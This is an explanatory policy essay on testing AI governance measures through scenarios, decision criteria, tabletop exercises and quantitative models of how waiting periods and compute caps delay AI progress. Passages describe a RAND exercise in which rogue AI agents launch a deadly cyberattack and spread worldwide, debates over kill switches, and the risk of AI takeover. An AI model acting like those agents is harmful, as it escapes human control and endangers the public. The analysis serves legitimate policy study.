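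*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments take years to make rules for a technology that changes in months. The EU AI Act took more than three years to pass, will be hard to amend, and does not cover many of the problems in the scenarios, including military uses, job losses and the concentration of power. The think tank recommends more technical expertise inside government, faster ways to evaluate and change rules, and foresight work that includes specific numbers. It also warns that countries lack the means to verify compliance with an international agreement, and that they may not cooperate seriously until after a major incident.

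These recommendations are sensible but too general to test against scenarios. "Faster ways to change rules" would need a deadline and a named authority before anyone could describe its effects. The set is also a poor basis for counting how often a measure succeeds. Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that the researchers left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. They didn't consider these futures unlikely, but futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers. Counting successes across the set would therefore overrate restrictions on open models. The dates may also be outdated. In Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026, but it was still rapid early that year. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

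### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is RAND's method for finding the conditions under which a measure fails. It replaces a handful of written scenarios with hundreds or thousands of futures, which a computer generates by varying the assumptions. Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on what counts as failure. They then test the measure in each future, look for what the failures have in common, change the measure to fix the weakness, and test it again.

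You can test a small case by hand. Suppose a government wants to delay the automation of AI research by at least three months without letting a foreign rival take the lead. Its developers may be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 months ahead of the rival. Kokotajlo estimates the American lead over China at about six months, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates it at perhaps eight. A compute cap might delay the developers by 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, and a waiting period by 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the rival keeps its pace, there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible futures for each measure. The measure fails in those where the delay is shorter than three months or longer than the lead.

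Each measure succeeds in 8 futures and fails in 12. All 12 of the cap's failures happen because the delay is longer than the lead, while 10 of the waiting period's 12 happen because the delay is too short. A government that prefers the cap should look for an agreement that also slows the rival, or add a clause that loosens the cap when the lead shrinks. One that prefers the waiting period should consider making it longer.

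The analyst chose which futures to include, so eight successes in 20 futures does not mean a 40% chance of success. For example, adding a lead of 12 months to the list would give the cap 12 successes out of 24 and the waiting period 10.

### Choosing by regret or by expected value

A single measure rarely does best in every future, so the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing among measures. The table below uses invented scores, where higher is better. A measure's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any measure gets in that future.

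| Measure | Slow progress | Fast progress | Fast progress with a rival ahead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | −40 | −20 | 45 |
| Waiting period | 6 | −10 | −15 | 15 |
| Compute cap | 0 | 5 | −35 | 20 |

Under fast progress, the cap scores best, with 5. Having no rule scores −40, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best one, is 45. Across the three futures, the waiting period's regrets are 4, 15 and 0, and the cap's are 10, 0 and 20. A decision-maker who wants to minimize the largest regret chooses the waiting period.

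Now suppose the decision-maker accepts probabilities of 0.1 for slow progress, 0.8 for fast progress and 0.1 for fast progress with a rival ahead. The expected values are:

- No rule: 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × (−40) + 0.1 × (−20) = −33
- Waiting period: 0.1 × 6 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−15) = −8.9
- Compute cap: 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × (−35) = 0.5

The cap has the best expected value. Comparing measures this way assumes that the probabilities are meaningful and that a gain in one future can make up for a loss in another, but the probabilities don't have to be exact. If the chance of slow progress stays at 10%, the cap remains the best choice until the chance of a rival being ahead exceeds about 37%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% can therefore agree on the cap.

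Minimising the largest regret requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when experts can't agree on any. But it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. The cap would rank below the waiting period even if the chance of a rival being ahead were one in a thousand.

The result also depends on which options are compared. Suppose someone adds a moratorium that scores −15, 20 and −50. Its largest regret is 35, so nobody using this criterion would choose it. But its score of 20 under fast progress raises the waiting period's largest regret to 30, while the cap's stays at 20, so the criterion now favours the cap. A lobbyist could change the recommendation by proposing a measure that has no chance of adoption. Choosing the measure whose worst score is highest avoids this problem, and here it favours the waiting period with or without the moratorium. However, that criterion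 ignores all of each measure's other scores.

Both regret and expected value also require scores on a common scale. If the cap scored −25 instead of −35 with a rival ahead, its largest regret in the original table would fall to 10 and it would beat the waiting period. Reasonable experts might disagree about a score by well over 10 points.

### Whose futures are they?

Critics can object that scenarios only repeat what their writers already believed. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found *AI 2040* so implausible that it was hard to know where to start, because Lee doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Readers who agree with Lee would not see a story about delaying superintelligence as evidence that a government should delay it.

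One way to check a scenario is to have outsiders review it. The writer Andy Masley reviewed *AI 2040* before publication. He was agnostic about its main assumptions but had trouble finding flaws in the conclusions that followed from them. A reviewer in that position can check the reasoning but not the assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry. The first draft of its arms race scenario led to open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long standoff more plausible, so the researchers wrote both endings.

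But those experts included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and the researchers had also drawn on an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Both organisations concluded that an international agreement would need better verification. Their shared conclusion is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never worked together.

Another approach is to write more scenarios. The AI Futures Project varies its starting conditions, so superintelligence arrives by default in 2030 in *AI 2040*, later than in *AI 2027*. Because the same people wrote both, this tests their uncertainty about dates better than their view of the world. Kokotajlo would like other people to publish rival scenarios and then argue about which is more realistic. Tabletop exercises add live opponents, and language models can draft many more scenarios with little effort, though the models may share blind spots.

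To test a single measure, an evaluator could ask a supporter, an opponent and someone who expects slow AI progress to write scenarios from the same starting date, then look for the first event on which they disagree. Suppose a compute cap takes effect in April in all three scenarios. In June, the largest company cuts its research in the supporter's scenario but moves it to a data centre abroad in the opponent's. The evaluator can then investigate how quickly the company could obtain enough computing power abroad and whether the law would still apply to it there.

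## Exercises with human players

A tabletop exercise can help when scenario writers disagree, because players decide what some of the actors do. To see whether a compute cap would drive research abroad, the writers can ask a player to run an imaginary company that wants to protect its lead, and watch what the player does.

### How designers build an exercise

Designers give each player a role, with goals, powers and sometimes private information, and brief the players on the starting situation. Players then talk, bargain and choose their moves in turns that each represent a few days or months. After each turn, an umpire decides what the moves led to, which is called adjudication. Umpires who rely on judgement can handle surprising moves well, while fixed rules, often with dice, make separate games easier to compare. In a debriefing at the end, players explain their choices and say what they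 would do differently.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a very light version of this format, which RAND uses in its series of the same name. Each game takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, most players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players have to advise the President. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread around the world. The players advise the President again and then review their earlier choices. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

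RAND's researchers wrote both turns in advance, so the AI agents spread no matter what the players recommend in the first turn. This keeps the game short and gives every group the same problem, but it means no recommendation can succeed or fail. To test a rule, an evaluator needs a game in which the rule can change what happens next.

### Turning an exercise into a test

The evaluator and the exercise designer should agree on the question first. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* explains that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while focused ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. For example, asking how governments should handle powerful AI will start a good discussion, but asking what a company will do with a new model during a 90-day waiting period can produce a testable prediction.

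The exercise also needs a baseline. If a company uses its new model early despite the waiting period, the designer can't tell from one game whether it would have done so even earlier without the rule. The designer therefore has to run the game with and without the rule, keep the roles, briefing and umpire's instructions otherwise identical, and randomly assign several groups to each version. A group can play both versions, but it will learn from the first, so half of the groups should start with the rule and half without it.

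Before anyone plays, the evaluator decides what the notetakers will record. For a waiting period, the list might be:

| Indicator | What notetakers record |
|---|---|
| Delay | Game days between the end of training and the model's first use in AI research |
| Evasion | Whether the company gets round the wait, and how |
| Enforcement | Game days before the regulator learns of a breach and acts |
| Exemptions | Whether the government grants one, and why |
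| Side effect | Whether a foreign rival takes the lead |

Suppose eight groups play, four of them with the waiting period. The company uses its new model for research within 90 days in all four games without the waiting period, but in only two of the four games with it. The difference looks large, but it is weak evidence that the waiting period had an effect. Even if it had none, there would be a 21% chance that the two companies that held back were both in games with the waiting period. If all four companies under the waiting period had held back, the equivalent chance would be about 1.4%.

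The two evasions may be more useful to the drafters than the count. For example, one company might have given the new model to a start-up to do the research, while the other might have described its research as safety work. The drafters could try to close both loopholes without knowing how often real companies would use them.

### What RAND's players found missing

Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government will be able to manage artificial general intelligence mainly by making rules in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they use their games to identify the information, capabilities and prepared plans ("playbooks") that officials would want during a crisis. Girven, who works on the series, says RAND had run 52 games by October 2025, using nine scenarios and taking more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the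 hundreds.

The largest published set of exercises concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, in which advanced AI causes severe economic disruption. Players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. RAND concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The report also gathers the capabilities, playbooks and recommendations that players thought necessary for a period when economic stability, social legitimacy and technical control might all collapse.

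The players' agreement suggests what people in these positions think they would lack. It isn't evidence that mass job losses are coming, because the scenarios assumed severe disruption from the start. A government could test a remedy by replaying Economic Crisis with a new law in force, such as one that automatically extends unemployment benefits when unemployment rises by two percentage points. Notetakers would record how many game weeks passed before displaced workers received money, with and without the law.

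In the four Robot Insurgency games, the players' advice depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both at once, so players looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

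All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, including robots and self-driving vehicles, but doubted that the government could do this selectively. The government would need to coordinate at short notice with the companies that made and operated the machines, some of which were foreign. It would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing.

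Exercises are good at finding gaps where nobody clearly has the authority to act, or where the person who does is waiting for information from someone else. A bill requiring shutdown switches can look complete until a player asks who may order a shutdown and how the order would reach a manufacturer abroad. Some of RAND's players also thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines. Officials preparing a regulatory sandbox can look for similar gaps by acting out a few applications.

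Players can also raise responses that a drafter might overlook. In two of the games, they discussed how the public would react, including whether people might act against the AI themselves. For another RAND scenario, about biological threats, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals for better biological surveillance, early warning and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. These proposals are useful starting points for policy, but RAND hasn't tested whether any of them would work. Smith and colleagues say they will judge which policies are best only after running a single scenario enough times.

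### Races in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, an earlier game, gives players more influence over events. Four teams typically represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games in four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports their main findings. The companies generally end up in a race, and they often stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Misinformation, bias and other problems appear well before AI becomes very powerful. The facilitators also concluded that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe.

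These patterns suggest which measures to test. If companies mislead regulators about what they do, an evaluator should compare a rule that relies on companies' own reports with one that gives auditors access. If governments attack because they fear a rival's lead, an evaluator could test whether inspections reassure them. But the frequency of races is hard to interpret, because neglecting safety in a game harms nobody and players who expect a story about an AI race may start one.

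The AI Futures Project used exercises for another purpose, to help its writers produce a single best guess about the future. They ran roughly 25 while preparing *AI 2027* and also collected comments from more than 100 people. Using games this way is sensible, but the scenario and the games that informed it don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Rehearsals at AI companies

AI companies also run their own exercises. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely such event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic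 declined to comment.

The planning reportedly focuses on educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Planners assumed that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI, and that the economy's dependence on AI investment and the number of freely downloadable models would make a shutdown difficult.

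A rehearsal like this may help a company respond, but it doesn't test whether a rule would prevent the disaster. The disaster happens in every run because the scenario begins with it. A waiting period that halves the chance of an attack would look useless, since the players never see the attacks it prevents.

An evaluator could adapt the format to test a rule that applies after an incident. Curi mentions a bipartisan proposal to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. The evaluator could give half the groups legal power to order a shutdown and compare how long each group takes to contain the attack. The result would still depend on how the umpire decided whether the switch worked.

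### Small numbers, similar players and powerful umpires

Exercises can't supply the probabilities and effect sizes that a cost-benefit estimate needs. The Hoover Institution, an American research institute that runs wargames, says the games can explain how and why an outcome came about but don't predict what will happen in a crisis. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks likewise warns against expecting a credible prediction of how a new weapon will perform. A real race wouldn't be certain even if all 43 Intelligence Rising games had ended in one.

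A few games are often enough to discover a response, though. If one company in five would use a loophole, there is a 59% chance of seeing it used at least once in four games and an 89% chance in ten. Not seeing a response is less informative, because one that occurs in a quarter of all games still has about a 6% chance of never appearing in ten. Running more games reduces this problem, and short games like RAND's make that practical. Designers can also use language models as players, as the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes for a wargame about an Arctic crisis.

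Additional games help less if the players think alike. Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency games, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. These analysts made up 11 of the 12 players in the third game, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former government officials, so a difference between the results of those two games might reflect who was playing. RAND sought people from many agencies, but it also invited people whom other invitees recommended, which tends to bring in people who already know each other. Its list of participants includes nobody from an AI company.

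That omission matters little in a game about the National Security Council, but it would be serious in a test of a waiting period. People who have run AI research or advised developers on compliance should play the company, and people who know the rival country well should play its government. The designer should spread the different kinds of player evenly between games with and without the rule. Swapping roles in a second round can show whether a surprising move came from the role or from one unusual player.

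Designers often influence an exercise most through adjudication. Suppose a company secretly uses its new model on unmonitored chips, and the umpire rolls a die each turn to decide whether the regulator finds out. If the regulator finds out on a 5 or 6, it has a 70% chance of catching the company within three turns. If it finds out only on a 6, the chance falls to 42%. A designer could make the rule look enforceable or unenforceable by changing that one instruction, possibly without the players ever knowing.

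Organisers can address the umpire's influence on the result by publishing the umpire's rules before play, logging every ruling and repeating the game with different assumptions. A supporter and an opponent of the measure could also rule on the same moves separately, to show where the result depends on the umpire. Independent umpires are especially important if a company helps design a game about rules that would bind it. AI developers already take part in such work. The programme for SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) lists Google DeepMind among the presenters of a session on using games in AI governance.

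Evaluators can also check players' actions against evidence from outside the game. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combined observations from five exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research to study how businesses and civil society could reduce AI risks. If players get round a waiting period by giving the model to a start-up under contract, an evaluator can ask companies' lawyers whether the contract would be legal and ask start-ups whether they would have enough computing power to do the work.

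## Computer models of a measure's effects

A computer model can estimate how many months of delay would be lost if a company lent its new AI model to a start-up during a waiting period. Players in an exercise may discover this loophole, but watching them doesn't show how large its effect would be. To make the estimate, someone must first quantify how companies behave and how AI improves. Game-theoretic models predict what a few competitors will do when each one's best choice depends on the others. Agent-based models follow many firms that copy one another and adapt to a rule. Dynamic models trace how AI progress speeds up or slows down, so they are the usual source of claims that a rule would delay it by two months or a year.

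### Developers in a race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) used game theory in *To Regulate or Not* to find out when a race between AI developers needs regulation. In the simplest version, developers race in pairs for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast, but runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers then copy whichever behaviour earns more.

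For a short race, the result takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Count earnings as a share of the prize per unit of time. Two careful developers earn 1/2 each, and two careless ones earn *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. If a careless developer races a careful one, the careless one earns *s*(1 − *p*) and the careful one gets nothing. Developers as a group are therefore better off being careful if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

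But suppose half of all developers are careless. A careful one then earns 1/4 on average and a careless one earns 3*s*(1 − *p*)/4, so careful behaviour spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between them, because developers would all gain if everyone were careful, but competition pushes them to skip precautions. Above 78%, they are careful without a rule. Below 33%, a rule that makes everyone careful does harm because it delays benefits that were worth the risk. Han and colleagues also found that, under some conditions in longer races, society would gain from more risk-taking.

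The 33% limit includes only the developers' own losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower risks, and the public would bear most of the harm from the catastrophes that worry supporters of a waiting period. The model's upper limit is more useful because it shows that developers can knowingly run a risk as high as 70% if being careful means losing the race, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary commitments would hold.

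### Many firms that adapt

Agent-based models are useful when firms learn from each other. Suppose complying with a rule costs €400,000 a year, and 100 firms could escape it by splitting their systems. Splitting would cost each firm a different amount, spread evenly between €100,000 and €700,000. An analyst who looks at each firm separately would expect 50 to split. But lawyers get better at splitting systems with practice, so each firm that splits might lower the cost for all the others by €2,000. Once 50 firms have split, the cost has fallen by €100,000, and splitting is cheaper than complying for about 67 firms. As more firms split, the cost falls further, and the number settles at 75. If regulators cut the cost of compliance to €250,000, the number settles at about 38.

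Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) simulated such a population in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*. They placed the developers from the race model in a network, where each competed with its neighbours and copied the successful ones. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, the conflict between private and common interest shrank, and so did the need for regulation. Interventions aimed at a small minority could also move the whole population towards safety, but there was no such minority in a network where everyone had similar connections.

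This gives some support to rules that cover only a handful of large companies, as SB 27 would, but only if smaller developers imitate the leaders. If they treat a leader's restraint as a chance to catch up, the same network could spread the opposite behaviour. The simulated developers also have only a few simple strategies, which don't include hiring lawyers or moving abroad.

### A small model of AI speeding up AI research

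A dynamic model of AI progress has to include feedback, since better AI helps researchers build the next AI. Suppose a company has to build four generations of AI systems, each needing 12 months of work at today's speed, and each finished generation doubles the speed of research. The generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in total.

Now suppose a rule requires researchers to build each generation using the model from two generations earlier. They can't use the first generation to build the second, so the second also takes 12 months. The third takes 6 and the fourth takes 3, which brings the total to 33 months, including 12 for the first. The rule adds 10.5 months without pausing work.

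A waiting period of a fixed number of days has a smaller effect, because researchers can switch to the new model when the wait ends. With a two-month wait, they spend the first two months of the second generation at the old speed and finish 2 of its 12 months of work. The other 10 take 5 months at double speed, so the second generation takes 7 months instead of 6. The third and fourth also take a month longer each, and the total rises to 25.5 months. A nine-month wait, the example that AI Futures Project gave in August 2026, would bring the total to 33 months.

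The doubling is an assumption, so an evaluator should vary it. This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's assumptions, one at a time or together, to see which ones most affect the result.

| Each new model multiplies research speed by | Time for four generations without a rule | Delay from a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 48 months | None |
| 1.5 | 28.9 months | 2 months |
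| 2 | 22.5 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 17.8 months | 3.6 months |

The wait has the largest effect when AI speeds up research most, which is also when the danger is greatest. AI Futures Project points out that this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt this speedup, since they would expect the rule to change little.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model applies the same idea in far more detail. Its inputs include forecasts of the leading developer's computing power and number of human researchers. It divides the computing power into fixed shares for training, experiments and running AI programmers.

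Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a developer triples its training compute and finds methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. The feedback then runs as follows:

1. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
2. Human and AI programmers, together with computing power for experiments, determine how much experimental work the company can do. Extra programmers help less and less if computing power doesn't grow too.
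3. The model multiplies experimental work by research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. AI replaces researchers whose taste is worse than its own.
4. The result, called research effort, raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

Step 4 includes diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find. If *S* is software efficiency and *R* is research effort, *S* grows at a rate of *R* × *S*<sup>1−β</sup>. With β at 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the percentage growth rate unless research effort doubles. Whether progress speeds up dramatically or slows down depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the diminishing returns. In the December 2025 version, improvements in taste alone were enough in 38% of simulations using Eli Lifland's parameters.

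Data supports some of the parameter values, and the rest are the modellers' guesses. The program therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation: it draws a value for each uncertain parameter from a plausible range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times with new draws.

The modeller represents a measure by changing the part of the loop it affects. A waiting period makes research depend on an older AI model, a research compute cap reduces the computing power for research and training, and a postponed training run delays the arrival of a new AI model while experiments continue. Since August 2026, the computer model has explicitly simulated the leading developer's training runs, which makes measures like these easier to represent.

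Modelling a measure also requires assumptions about how well it works. In August, AI Futures Project modelled its proposed minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leave 5% for making AI more capable. It assumed that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% would, so it in effect simulated a company with 10% for capabilities. If this spillover were three times as large, the company would in effect have 20%, and the rule would be much looser than it appears.

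An evaluator should run each draw twice, with and without the measure, and record the difference. Suppose five draws put a milestone 5, 8, 10, 20 and 50 months away, and a waiting period delays it by 3, 2, 2.5, 1 and 0.5 months. The median delay is 2 months. Comparing only the median dates gives 2.5 months, because the median date moves from 10 months to 12.5. The range of delays, from 0.5 to 3 months, is at least as important as either figure. The delay here is longest in the run where the milestone is closest.

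### Estimates for four measures

These are AI Futures Project's estimates from November and December 2026. In the table, "AI research" means AI can do all AI research as well as the best human researchers, and "office work" means nearly all white-collar jobs.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
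| Waiting period of 14 days | AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Office work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to a training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Research compute cap of 15% from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI | About a year |

The first five rows are medians, and Lifland warns that the distributions behind the waiting-period figures are wide. The last row is a rough estimate by Dean and Larsen, so the cap's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table.

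The estimates for waiting periods follow the same pattern as the small model. The delay is about as long as the wait when AI can do all AI research, and nearly twice as long as the wait when AI can do most office work, because the rule slows each new model in turn.

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run has almost no effect compared with the company's 14-day wait, even though it is three times as long, because it happens only once and research continues in the meantime. In the small model, stopping all work for six weeks would make the fourth generation six weeks late. If 94% of the work continued, that generation would be two or three days late. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the model's.

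Even a complete pause might delay a developer by less time than the pause lasts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts a developer that resumes at its old rate after a pause with one that catches up to where it would have been. If chips and ideas accumulate during a six-week pause and let the developer recover four weeks, the lasting delay is two weeks. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two extremes but doesn't know where.

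The estimate for the cap is easy to check roughly by hand. In Dean and Larsen's example split, a company devotes 66% of its computing power to capabilities. A 15% cap would reduce that by a factor of 4.4. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With the same labour, progress would slow by a factor of 4.4<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 1.95. If the intelligence explosion was a year away, the cap would delay it by almost another year.

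A different kind of model leads to a similar figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that software can't improve itself without more computing power. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. But a cap on the share of compute used for research doesn't change the growth rate. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to its pre-cap level after about 13 months, and the delay should level off at roughly that length.

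Both calculations depend on the starting share. A company that used only 30% of its computing power for research would have to halve that share, and Tadepalli's formula would then give a delay of about four months instead of a year. A legislator should therefore find out how much of their computing power companies use for research before relying on the headline estimate.

A cap and a waiting period could work well together, because a cap takes effect at once and a waiting period does more as feedback gets stronger. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) recommend using both if political feasibility is no obstacle. They rate caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and would push for whichever is clearly easier to pass. The details of a law can change this comparison. For example, Lifland and colleagues fear that SB 27's exemption for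 smaller models could leave its waiting period with little effect.

### A model with eight parameters

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, which makes it hard for an outsider to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* presents an alternative with eight. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and Thomas Kwa built this one in about 15 hours in February 2026. Software efficiency *S* grows at a rate of

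(*L* / (1 − *f*))<sup>α</sup> × *C*<sup>ζ</sup> × *S*<sup>1−β</sup>,

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 10%, and each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work. The exponent α makes the gain smaller than tenfold. As *C* × *S* rises, so does *f*, but it never quite reaches 100%.

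Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research was in 2032. Kwa deliberately kept the model conservative by leaving out full automation and AI with better research taste than any human. It still predicted enormous gains by 2035, so the conclusion that AI will greatly speed up its own development doesn't depend on the most elaborate parts of the AI Futures Model. But the agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because Kwa based the simpler model on the AI Futures Model and drew on other forecasting models for its parameters.

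METR didn't use the model to test any policy, though a compute cap is easy to enter because *C* is an input. Kwa's parameter ranges put ζ between about 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing research compute by 4.4 would then slow research by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7, more than Tadepalli's formula implies. An evaluator could therefore get quite different delays from two reasonable models, even before considering loopholes. A waiting period is harder to test this way because its largest estimated effect comes after AI has automated AI research, a period Kwa's model isn't meant to cover.

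The smaller model makes sensitivity analysis easier. Kwa varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random. The date depended heavily on how fast ideas get harder to find and on how much more efficient AI has to become before it can take over more of the work. It would fall after 2036 only if both parameters were high, so an evaluator should also change assumptions in combination. In the larger model, Kwa found that one parameter, which governs whether each doubling in task length is easier than the last, could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

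A parameter that greatly changes the date a model predicts may have little effect on the delay a measure causes. In the small model above, tripling research speed with each generation instead of multiplying it by 1.5 brings the end forward by 11 months, but lengthens the delay from a two-month wait by only 1.6 months. Legislators choosing between measures mostly need to know the delay, so modellers should publish a sensitivity analysis for the delay as well as the date. Epoch AI advises users of GATE, its model of the economic effects of automation, to rely on it more for broad patterns than for exact numbers. It also advises them to change the settings slightly when a result looks strange, because a large jump may mean that the software has failed to find the right solution.

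### Revisions and their causes

The builders of the AI Futures Model changed their forecasts substantially within a year. When they released the model in December 2025, it put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model they had used for *AI 2027*. Lifland's median was then mid-2032. A few months later, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably automate all AI research, a later milestone, during 2027.

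The main reason for that last change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. In their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster.

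The modellers responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date for automating all AI research in those simulations was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but if fewer than 40 in 1,000 simulations match it, the new forecast rests on parameter combinations that the modellers had recently thought unlikely. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

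The error concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, and a waiting period works by reducing that speedup. In December 2025, the group concluded that partly automated research speeds up progress less than its earlier model assumed, which was a major reason for the later dates. The METR report suggests that this correction went too far. If so, a waiting period would probably delay AI by more than the old settings implied, but it would also have less time to take effect.

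Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power, and part of the extra progress comes from that computing power. Subtracting this part reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for half of that in proportional terms, AI alone has sped it up about 1.4 times. The feedback would then be weaker and computing power more important, so a cap would look better and a waiting period worse. Tadepalli draws the conclusion about the cap, that the evidence favours rules limiting research compute.

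The models are hard to test against historical data. Kwa wanted to test the simpler model on the years before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible, because AI had automated very little AI research before 2025. The policy estimates are even harder to test, since no company has yet worked under a long waiting period. If Anthropic recorded how its research speed changed when each 14-day wait ended, modellers would have a first measurement of a wait's effect.

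### Modellers who want a slowdown

The people who produced these estimates also campaign for slower AI development, and Dean and Larsen designed the compute cap whose effect they estimated. An advocate might choose assumptions that make a favoured measure look powerful or a rival proposal look too weak.

Little suggests that the modellers simply produced the numbers they wanted. They credited Anthropic's training delay with two or three days and said their own 15% cap would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. But people who want stronger measures also benefit from a finding that existing proposals are too weak, so the modest estimates don't prove that the modellers were neutral.

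The better safeguard is that others can check the work. Anyone can change the model's parameters on a public website. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing their values, although they reported that Lifland had first seen the output of a simplified version. A government that wanted to rely on the model could ask a sceptic of rapid AI progress to write down a full set of parameters before seeing any delays, then publish the sceptic's results alongside the forecasters'. It should also ask both sides about the model's structure. A sceptic who thinks AI progress will stall for lack of data can't fully express this by adjusting parameters, because the model has no separate input for data.

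### Whether a rival country would slow down too

Delaying American companies delays the world only if nobody else reaches the same point first. In the small model, suppose a rival country is six months behind and would finish the fourth generation after 28.5 months. With a two-month wait, the leader finishes after 25.5 months and stays ahead even if the rival doesn't slow down. Under the stricter rule, the leader has to use the model before last and finishes after 33 months, so who finishes first depends on how much the rival slows down.

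| Response of the rival | Rival finishes after | Leader's position |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 28.5 months | 4.5 months behind |
| Suffers half of the leader's delay | 33.75 months | Less than a month ahead |
| Suffers all of it | 39 months | 6 months ahead |

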